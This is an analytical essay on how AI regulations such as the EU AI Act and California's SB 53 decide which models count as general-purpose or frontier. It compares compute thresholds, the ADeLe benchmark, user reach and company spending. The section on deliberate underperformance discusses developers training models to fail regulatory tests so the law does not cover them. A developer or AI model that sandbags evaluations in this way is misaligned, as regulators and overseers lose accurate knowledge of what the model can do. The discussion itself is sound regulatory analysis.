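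OpenAI released two open models together, which allows a closer comparison. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that longer reasoning helps a small model most with problems already within its reach.

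### Leading models trained with less compute

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used far more training compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the usual increase at about a hundredfold, which would have brought GPT-5 to 10^27 FLOP. Instead, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model and probably used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

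Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why training GPT-5 with less compute was a better investment. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. If the new reasoning methods used in post-training cut the pre-training needed to roughly a tenth, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was also short of time, and applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and data.

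Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, and what is known of GPT-6 Astra fits that forecast. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training what he hoped would be the world's best model at its new data centre in Abilene, Texas. *GPT-6*, a page of news about the model, takes this to mean GPT-6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". These statements suggest a larger training run but don't prove there was one, because none of them gives a compute figure.

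Other developers had kept increasing their training compute. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. GPT-5 therefore shows that a developer can improve on its best model without a larger training run, but it doesn't show that training compute has stopped mattering. GPT-5 is also better evidence about the EU's 10^25 threshold than about the 10^23 one, because both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are clearly general-purpose.

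### Ord's case against training thresholds

Ord argued in early 2025 that inference scaling could break the approach of regulating AI by training compute. By his rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. Its training compute would still be below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the former US threshold of 10^26. Erben and colleagues accept some of this argument, writing that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now reason for longer when they answer.

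One reply is that a strong base model is still necessary. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this, and Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* also finds that training and inference compute can be exchanged only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Ord had already pointed out that extra inference often stops helping. In a later, milder version of his argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, October 2025), he writes that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them, because models with the most training compute can use extra inference too and are still likely to be the most capable.

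The other reply is that cost limits wide use. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and most customers won't pay for that. But someone who needs a single dangerous answer may be able to afford it. The cost of a given result also falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of tests falls by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, faster than the raw computing power of its chips. Cost may therefore delay wide access to an ability by only a year or two.

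Ord's argument is about dangerous models and is weaker when applied to generality. A model can be dangerous because of one task, so a developer or criminal could use 100,000 times the usual compute on that task alone. A general-purpose model has to do a wide range of tasks competently, and longer reasoning helps with some more than others. Ord expects it to help most with tasks where answers are easy to check or where people would also need a long time. It did little to improve o1's performance in chemistry, and OpenAI's human testers did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for some kinds of writing.

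Many everyday tasks, such as planning a journey, checking an invoice or finding the fault in a program, involve several steps. A small model that usually makes a mistake in one of those steps may become competent at all of these tasks if it has time to check its work. The extra time does not change its training compute.

Adding inference to the legal total would be difficult because the amount varies by task. The same model might use 200 tokens for a recipe and two million for a proof. Ord observes that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would regulate particular uses of them. He suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to reason at length, but admits that this would be more complicated and make it less certain which models were covered. The EU's code of practice more simply requires developers of the most advanced models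 to take inference compute into account when they assess risks.

### Whether to regulate the model or the system

The 10^23 FLOP test applies to a model, but people use systems, and current benchmarks often measure systems too. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model scores 67 on an index of programming tasks when it runs inside Codex, OpenAI's programming software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 70 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software. Some of that three-point difference may come from the software. The amount of reasoning also varies. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting.

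There is good reason to keep regulating models, even if regulators have to judge a model's abilities inside a system. A law that classified only systems would match what people use more closely, but one model can be part of thousands of systems, and their makers can change the tools or the amount of reasoning at any time. GPT-6 Astra, for example, runs in both OpenAI's Codex and another company's programming agent, Devin. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also largely concern training data, energy use and copyright, which OpenAI would know much more about than Devin's maker.

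Anyone assessing a model's generality has to use some kind of system to run it. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a language model without an interface as an "inert matrix", because nobody can give it instructions. They note that web search or a calculator can let a model do tasks it otherwise couldn't. They advise policymakers to decide which system components a model may use when its generality is assessed, but they don't propose a list.

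The choice can decide the result. Take an invented chatbot trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and suppose that it needs 60% to count as competent at a task:

| Task | Model alone | With a code runner | With a code runner and other AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Summarising reports | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Long sums | 35% | 95% | 95% |
| Analysing sales figures | 45% | 75% | 75% |
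| Translating into Finnish | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Drawing pictures | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Tasks done competently | 2 | 4 | 6 |

An examiner who tested the model alone might call it narrow, while one who tested it with every component would probably call it general-purpose. Its training compute is half the Commission's threshold in all three columns.

It seems fair to count the code runner, because the chatbot has to understand the problem and write a correct program, and almost any customer could give it the same tool. Counting the other AI models is harder to justify, because they do the translating and drawing while the chatbot only passes on the request. If that counted, a tiny program that forwarded every question to GPT-6 Astra would be a general-purpose model. Toolformer had both kinds of help, a calculator for arithmetic and a translation system that was another trained model.

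A fixed set of components would also give providers some certainty. A model's legal status would not change when a customer connected it to a new tool, and a provider could not make a model appear narrow by removing a calculator that every customer would add back. The rules would need to fix the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts as well. On AIME, o1 scored 74% when OpenAI allowed it one attempt and 93% when it allowed 1,000.

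Any such list would need frequent revision. Toolformer's five tools were a fairly complete set in 2023, but GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer, so it can fill in forms, install software and do research online. With a browser, it could open a translation website or another company's chatbot, so an examiner who wants to exclude help from other AI models would have to control which sites it can reach.

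## Measuring generality directly with tests

When Moës suggested in 2022 that the EU define general-purpose AI by an official test, no such test existed. Burden and colleagues designed most of such a test in their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. An examiner gives the model questions of known difficulty, scores it in four cognitive domains and combines the scores into one measure of generality. Burden and colleagues meant the method to last about two years and left the authorities to set the pass mark.

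### Four domains instead of a list of tasks

The framework starts from 14 cognitive abilities that earlier researchers had adapted from a standard theory of human intelligence. Burden and colleagues keep the four they consider most relevant:

- Attention and search: finding the right item in a mass of information, such as the clause about pets in a long lease.
- Comprehension and expression: understanding a text and putting ideas into words.
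- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: working out a general rule from examples.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning: using numbers and rules to reach a conclusion.

They leave out planning, navigation and social understanding, among others, and accept that a different selection could be defensible.

Testing domains avoids some of the trouble with counting tasks. The examiner doesn't have to decide whether summarising a lease and summarising a blood test are one task or two, because both draw on comprehension. However, the Act refers to tasks, and the framework assumes that a model competent in these domains can also do a wide range of tasks.

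Before testing, the examiner excludes models that cannot take instructions for different tasks. This rules out most of the narrow models in the Commission's guidelines. A chess program or a weather model, for example, cannot follow an instruction to do anything else.

The examiner tests each remaining model in a medium it can use, so a speech model would get spoken questions. If a model works in several media, its best result counts. Image generators are harder to test, because it's hard to show logical reasoning by drawing. The test set that Burden and colleagues recommend contains only text, so examiners can't yet use it to classify the image and video models that the Commission's compute criterion covers.

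### How ADeLe scores a model

The recommended test set, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), has 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe how they built it. They wrote instructions for rating each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, and had a language model apply them. People checked a sample of the ratings.

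In one psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for it, a model has to understand that Sally falsely believes the marble is still in the basket. The question may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating individual questions is useful because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The ADeLe Team, which built the test set, checked 14 benchmarks against their designers' claims. It found that the questions in nine of them did not properly measure any of the abilities the designers claimed. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another.

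To score a model in one domain, the examiner follows four steps:

1. Keep the questions that demand at least as much of this domain as of any other.
2. Work out the share of correct answers at each level of difficulty.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to those shares.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. That level is the model's score.

Suppose a model answers 95% of the level 1 questions correctly, then 88%, 70%, 45% and 20% at levels 2 to 5. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about level 3.8, which is the model's score. The 50% mark is a convention from psychological testing. It doesn't mean the model gets half its everyday work wrong, because the model does much better on easier questions. The legal standard for "competently" would be a separate threshold, such as a score of 3.5.

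There is good evidence that the ratings measure something real. The ADeLe Team used them to predict which questions GPT-4o would answer correctly. Given one question GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, the predictor rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 88% of the time. For kinds of task the predictor had not seen, the figure was 85%.

### Why the rule for combining scores matters

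Take two invented models, one with domain scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another that scores 4 in every domain. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average, and also a simple count of the domains in which a model passes:

| Rule | Scores 5, 5, 5, 1 | Scores 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Geometric mean: (5 × 5 × 5 × 1)^(1/4) | 3.34 | 4.0 |
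| Harmonic mean: 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Domains at 3.5 or above | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

At a threshold of 3.5, the uneven model passes on the arithmetic mean and fails on the other two. It also passes if the law requires three good domains, but not if it requires all four. The two models have the same arithmetic mean, although the second is plainly more even. Hernández-Orallo, whose 2021 measure of generality rewarded consistency, co-wrote the framework.

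Burden and colleagues lean towards the arithmetic mean because it is simple and gave nearly the same results as the others for the 15 models they examined. The largest difference was for OpenAI's o1, which scored 5.33 on the arithmetic mean and 5.19 on the harmonic mean. They also suggest requiring a pass in three of the four domains, since even the best models have occasional weaknesses.

But all 15 were language models trained on a broad range of text, so their fairly even scores aren't surprising. A regulator is more likely to need the test for an unusual model, such as one trained almost entirely on code. The choice of average could decide whether such a model counts as general, and the geometric or harmonic mean would do more to stop high scores in three domains from offsetting a very low score in the fourth.

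ADeLe also measures models with uneven abilities less reliably. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a model that scores 6 in mathematics and computing but 1 in natural science. It will probably fail a question that needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 science because it doesn't know the science. ADeLe counts this failure in the mathematics score, which ends up too low, and leaves it out of the science score, which then lacks some of the evidence of the model's weakness.

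### A small model that beats a much larger one

Burden and colleagues applied the averages to ADeLe results for models from OpenAI and Meta and for the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table gives the arithmetic means for ten of the 15 models. The compute figures are new estimates from the 6ND formula, using the parameter counts and training tokens that the developers reported. They exclude the distillation, which added little compute.

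| Model | Arithmetic mean | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | not published |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.35 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | not published |
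| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion | 4.40 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | not published |

A threshold of 4.0 would include the distilled model with 14 billion parameters and exclude Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Llama 3.1 has 29 times as many parameters and used about 24 times as much training compute, so ranking the two models by either measure would put them in the wrong order.

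Size is still a good guide within each family. The Llama models' scores rise from 1.61 to 3.73 as the models get larger, and the distilled models' scores rise from 2.85 to 4.40. But the gains shrink towards the top. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored 3.63, only 0.10 below the 405-billion-parameter model, which is more than four times the size.

The choice of domains partly explains why the distilled models do so well. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge scores depend mostly on its size, while long chains of thought raise its scores for reasoning and abstraction. The framework tests reasoning and abstraction but uses none of ADeLe's five knowledge scales. If it also tested knowledge, the largest Llama would probably score better relative to the small reasoning models. A regulator could defend leaving knowledge out, since a model can look facts up, but the decision would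 change which companies have duties.

### Problems with the suggested threshold

Burden and colleagues do not formally recommend a threshold, but they write that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well. They say that models people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, qualify at that threshold. But GPT-4o scored 3.90 in their own table, so it fails. The highest threshold they tested that GPT-4o passes is 3.75, which Llama 3.1 would miss by 0.02.

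A threshold of 4.0 would exclude Llama 3.1 from the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, even though the model's training compute is more than three times the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

Even a threshold of 3.0 may be too high, because it would exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 2.30. That would be odd, since GPT-3.5 Turbo ran the free version of ChatGPT while the EU was negotiating these rules, and ChatGPT was a large part of the reason for them. A threshold of about 2.0 would include GPT-3.5 Turbo and would sort the models with known compute the same way as the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters would be the only model in the table to fail either test.

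The framework's chart of ability against training compute also contains an error. Its scale stops near 10^22 FLOP, although it covers the whole Llama family. Erben and colleagues put the largest Llama at about 3.8 × 10^25. The formula in the chart's caption, 6ND, gives nearly the same answer:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The chart therefore understates that model's training compute by a factor of more than 1,000, and even the smallest Llama should be off its right-hand edge. The mistake doesn't affect the ability scores, but anyone who used the chart to choose a compute threshold would set it far too low.

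### Results for newer models

The models in the table are old by 2026 standards. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models, including newer ones. At least one model has now passed level 5 on every group of scales the analysis examined, but ADeLe has no questions rated above level 5, so scores beyond that are extrapolations. The results also exclude Anthropic's Claude models and cover only text questions answered without tools. The ADeLe Team says this version predates much more powerful models and has called for help with a new version.

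This ceiling matters less for judging generality than for identifying the most advanced models. A test for general-purpose status only has to be accurate near the pass mark, which is likely to be well below level 5, so it doesn't need to distinguish a level 6 model from a level 8 one. For this purpose, adding images, speech and tools to a new version would help more than adding higher levels.

### A score for the most advanced models

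*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, addresses a different legal question, whether a general-purpose model is among the most capable. The study combines scores from several benchmarks using principal component analysis. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and this method finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures how the models differ.

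Hobbhahn and colleagues tried it on 33 models and four benchmarks. These were MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The method gave each benchmark a weight. To score a model, the examiner writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The threshold is the score of a reference model, for which they used GPT-4o:

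| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The products add up to 6.23, so Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. A model that scores higher would count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the threshold only for illustration, and by July 2025 they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

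This score measures high capability but barely measures breadth. A hypothetical model that scored 80%, 70% and 95% on the first three benchmarks and zero on programming would get 1.30 and pass easily. A chatbot that writes good letters and translates well would get no direct credit for either, because none of the four benchmarks tests them. The score may be acceptable for finding the most advanced models, but it would be a poor definition of generality.

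Adding more benchmarks wouldn't fully solve this. As the ADeLe Team points out, the results of principal component analysis depend on which models are compared. If nearly all of them have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains little of the difference between them and may disappear from the results. Summarising a page is obviously part of being general-purpose, but it could count for very little because almost every language model can now do it. Earlier studies using such methods disagreed on whether language models have one, two or three underlying abilities.

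The trial data also had faults, which Hobbhahn and colleagues largely acknowledge. DeepSeek's R1 came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. The small Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, was given a score of 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which can't be right. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept and say a real version would need much more care.

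Removing any one benchmark changed the order of the models only slightly, but a small change can matter near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and three or four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have closed the gap.

### When benchmarks become too easy

A benchmark stops being useful for ranking models once they all do well on it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists GPQA Diamond scores of 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions, so the benchmark has little room left to separate these models.

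Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing benchmarks and thresholds every six months and retiring a benchmark when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. The regulator could lower that maximum to allow for faulty questions. The researchers already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had become too easy.

ADeLe handles this better because its scores refer to question difficulty, so researchers can add harder questions without changing what level 3 means. A benchmark that is too easy for leading models can also remain useful for testing generality, as long as narrow models fail it.

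### Questions that leak into training data

If test questions and their answers were in a model's training data, the model could score well by recalling them, and a narrow model might look general. The risk is high for ADeLe because it draws on public benchmarks, many of which people discuss and copy online.

One of ADeLe's scales rates how unusual a question is, which helps indicate whether a model could have memorised it. Burden and colleagues also recommend replacing questions regularly and rewording them to see if the score falls. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers from training on the test questions and might add hidden ones.

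Hidden questions are the strongest protection, but they make it harder for companies to test their own models. A start-up that wants to know its legal position needs either the questions or a service that will run them. A workable compromise would be to publish one set of questions for self-assessment and keep another hidden for disputed cases, although a company could then pass the public test and still get a different result from the regulator.

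### Deliberate underperformance

Uuk and colleagues had warned that a developer might avoid the law by deliberately training its model to fail the test questions, or by running the test in a way that gets poor answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would damage the developer's reputation, since customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model. They also want detailed rules for running each test. If the regulator gets a much better result using the method the developer claims to have used, they think the regulator's result should count.

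The argument from reputation works well for a company that sells a chatbot to the public. It is weaker for a company that sells one specialised product, because its customers may never look at a general exam score. A company that sells a model for legal documents, for example, could be happy to fail at mathematics. The regulator's power to repeat the test is a better safeguard.

Honest companies can also get different results for the same model on the same test. GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA Diamond in Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, 49.9% in DeepSeek's comparison and 53.6% in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*. The tests may have used different versions of the model or different instructions. Using the highest figure instead of the lowest would raise GPT-4o's combined score by about 0.3, enough to move it past the next model in the ranking, Qwen2.5-72B. Burden and colleagues therefore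 want fixed prompts and settings, public testing code and the same tools for every model.

### The cost for small companies

Running the questions is cheap. If a model with three billion parameters wrote 2,000 tokens for each ADeLe question, it would use about 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP:

2 × (3 × 10^9) × 16,108 × 2,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^17

That is about 1/500,000 of the computation at the Commission's threshold. Zhou and colleagues also made a shorter version of the test, which gives similar results.

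Staff time is a more serious burden. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too burdensome if it costs over $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days, and in such cases they would use a sample of the questions. They also propose testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, would need no further tests.

Testing a model costs more than applying the compute criterion, which usually requires only a multiplication. A small company could probably afford the tests once, but repeating them every six months under new rules would be more of a burden, especially for a company close to the threshold.

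### Which people to compare models with

Burden and colleagues would like to express difficulty in human terms, so that about one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 can answer a level 4 question. Scores would be easier to understand, but a threshold of 4.0 would look very demanding. A model at that threshold would have an even chance of answering a question that only one person in 10,000 can answer, which is much more than "competently" normally means.

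The scores in their table are not yet calibrated this way, and the existing levels don't fit the pattern. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) compared the levels with people's results on school exams and reasoning tests, and estimated how much rarer success becomes with each level. The last column multiplies their figures over three levels.

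| Domain | Rarer by, per level | Rarer by, from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.2 times | about 5,100 times |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 times | about 32 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 times | about 5 times |
| Comprehension | 1.6 times | about 4 times |
| Original assumption | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If these estimates are roughly right, a 4 is far rarer in attention than in comprehension. An average that treats the two as equal has no clear meaning in human terms, whichever kind of mean the regulator chooses.

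The estimates are uncertain, however. Romero and colleagues asked language models to convert the results of particular groups, such as 15-year-old pupils, into success rates for the whole world. When checked against known results from an international school exam, the estimates were moderately good for the United States and England but had almost no relation to the real pattern in countries such as Singapore and Finland. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* treats the worldwide estimates as too fragile to use and instead compares models directly with pupils aged 13 and 14. It finds that the best models overtook strong pupils between mid-2023 and mid-2024 wherever a comparison was possible.

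Direct testing becomes impractical at high levels of difficulty. To find one person who can answer a question at the one-in-100,000 level, a researcher might have to test 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts for the hard ones.

The larger difficulty is that the Act doesn't say whose competence matters. The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so matching it is easier than matching working adults, and matching specialists is harder still. A regulator could avoid choosing a group by using a reference model, as Hobbhahn and colleagues do, and count any model at least as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example. It would then have to justify its choice of reference model.

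### Results that arrive after training

A provider could run ADeLe on the finished model to learn whether it counts as general-purpose before launch, when the duties begin. But the provider would need to have kept records of the training data from the start, in case the model qualified.

Developers can also test partly trained versions or smaller models and use the results to forecast how the finished model will perform. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which a combined benchmark score rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but they warn that predicting a model's capabilities this way is still difficult. Developers can forecast a model's training compute much more easily.

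### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines left open the use of benchmarks in future. On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published the framework and the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, along with four other studies, and said it expected them to inform policy under the Act. The studies give their authors' opinions and do not bind the Commission.

The experts had worked with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025, and their work contributed to the guidelines. So officials probably knew about direct tests of generality when they chose compute as the criterion. At the end of July 2026, the criterion was still 10^23 FLOP.

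The Commission could add a test without amending the Act, because the compute criterion is only in its guidelines. Paragraph 20 already requires someone to judge what a model can do when the compute figure misclassifies it, and both sides in a dispute could use ADeLe results as evidence. The Commission would first have to choose which domains to test, how to average the scores and where to set the pass mark.

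## Other ways to decide which models and companies a law covers

A test such as ADeLe measures what a model can do. A law can also cover a model because officials have singled it out, because many people use it or because its developer is rich. Most of these criteria are meant to identify danger or influence rather than breadth, and they depend on somebody having already decided whether the model is general-purpose. Each covers some models it shouldn't and misses others it should.

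The most direct criterion would be the risk of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues want AI regulators to explore similar limits, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

### Designation by the Commission

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider:

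- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the forms of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact on the EU market at 10,000 registered business users
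- the number of registered end users

The item on evaluations covers much of what a compute figure leaves out. A small model that reasons at length and uses a browser well might look ordinary by its parameters, data and compute but do very well in an evaluation. However, the annex doesn't say how much weight each item should get, so two officials could disagree about the same evidence.

Erben and colleagues argue that the compute threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models the threshold misses. The Commission does have that power, but somebody has to notice the model first. Providers have no duty to report models below the threshold, so such a model could be on sale for months before anyone examines it. After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of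 systemic-risk models, so outsiders should be able to see which models it has designated.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it can't use this power on a model that only designs proteins, even if that model could help someone make a toxin. The Act also has no similar procedure for declaring a model general-purpose, so officials have to apply the definition case by case, as paragraph 20 of the guidelines allows.

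Officials' discretion is harder to defend when nobody knows the criteria. ARI, a US advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). If so, an American developer can't tell in advance whether the government will hold back its model, while a European developer can at least read the criteria listed in Annex XIII.

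### Counting a model's users

A model can influence society without being especially capable. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, that proposes using a model's number of users as a sign of systemic risk. A chatbot's slightly biased answers about a medicine have little effect if 50 people read them, but they could change what a whole country believes about the medicine if 50 million do.

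Röttger and Hovy define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example through a chatbot, an image generator or a programming interface. Providers would report their user numbers to the AI Office every month. Providers with only a few thousand users would be exempt, while a model with millions could face extra oversight. Most companies already collect these figures, so reporting them should be cheap.

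A test based on reach, meaning how many users a model has, would cover a popular small model that falls below every compute threshold. But reach doesn't measure generality, since an app that only translates could have 100 million users. This wouldn't be a problem in the EU, where a model must be general-purpose before its reach can make it a systemic-risk model. A law that used reach alone would cover the translation app and miss a versatile model with few users.

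The definition also leaves out people whom a model affects indirectly. If 20 recruiters use a model to sort 50,000 job applications, the model's reach is 20, although it may have influenced 50,000 people's chances of a job. The users of openly released models are also hard to count, because anyone can download a model and run it privately without the provider knowing.

Another weakness of a rule based on reach is that a provider can't know before training how popular its model will be. Such a rule would therefore suit duties that can begin after release, such as monitoring for bias, better than duties to keep records during training. CADE notes that the change would bring more providers under regulation and that officials would need new expertise in social effects such as misinformation.

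### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, regardless of the properties of their individual models. Its sample law would apply to any developer that spent over $1 billion on relevant research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure as an illustration and say a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

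They accept proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but they object to training compute because it has become a poor proxy and is hard to define. For example, a training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and the law would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning while people use it, some of the computation spent on answers might count as training. Each US state could answer such questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not in another.

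Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A company could let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It could also run dozens of small models together, each below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US law often regulates as companies because their products change quickly and one bad internal process can make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because drugs change slowly.

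Regulating the company avoids much of the dispute over when a modified model becomes a new one. The law could require a developer to report every few months on any major new abilities in the systems it is training, storing or selling. The developer wouldn't have to decide whether an update created a new model, because its duties would be the same either way.

A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would target the risk more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. A rule based on company spending doesn't create this incentive, because a company can't escape it by running fewer safety tests.

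One objection is that a company could hide its size, for example by splitting $1.5 billion of spending among three subsidiaries with budgets of $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because they estimate that only five to ten US companies are at the frontier. Their reply is convincing as long as the law counts affiliates together.

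Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. If a model well behind the leaders could help someone build a biological weapon, a rule that covered only the biggest spenders would not apply to its developer. They think the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They suggest that society would have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

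Their approach still requires a definition of generality. The sample law counts only research meant to produce models that can "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks" with abilities comparable to typical human cognition. Without that condition, the law would cover a carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving software. The condition raises the same questions about a "wide range" as the EU's definition, but it concerns the developer's aim, which the developer knows before training. In practice, few borderline cases would arise among companies spending $1 billion a year.

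A spending test would be a poor way to decide where the EU's ordinary duties for general-purpose models apply. A company that builds a CV sorter on another developer's model needs to know the model's limits, whether the developer spent $5 million or $5 billion.

### California's mixture of breadth, compute and revenue

California's SB 53 combines tests of the model and the company. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, gives three definitions that build on each other:

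- A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and had annual gross revenue above $500 million together with its affiliates.

California's definition of a foundation model resembles the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, but it refers to what the developer designed the model to do. Suppose a company trains a model to sort customer complaints and finds that it can also translate and write code. The EU would consider whether the model displays generality, whereas in California the company could argue that it never designed the model to be general. That argument is unlikely to matter much at 10^26 operations, because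 the chips for such a run cost about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and few companies would build a general model unintentionally at that cost.

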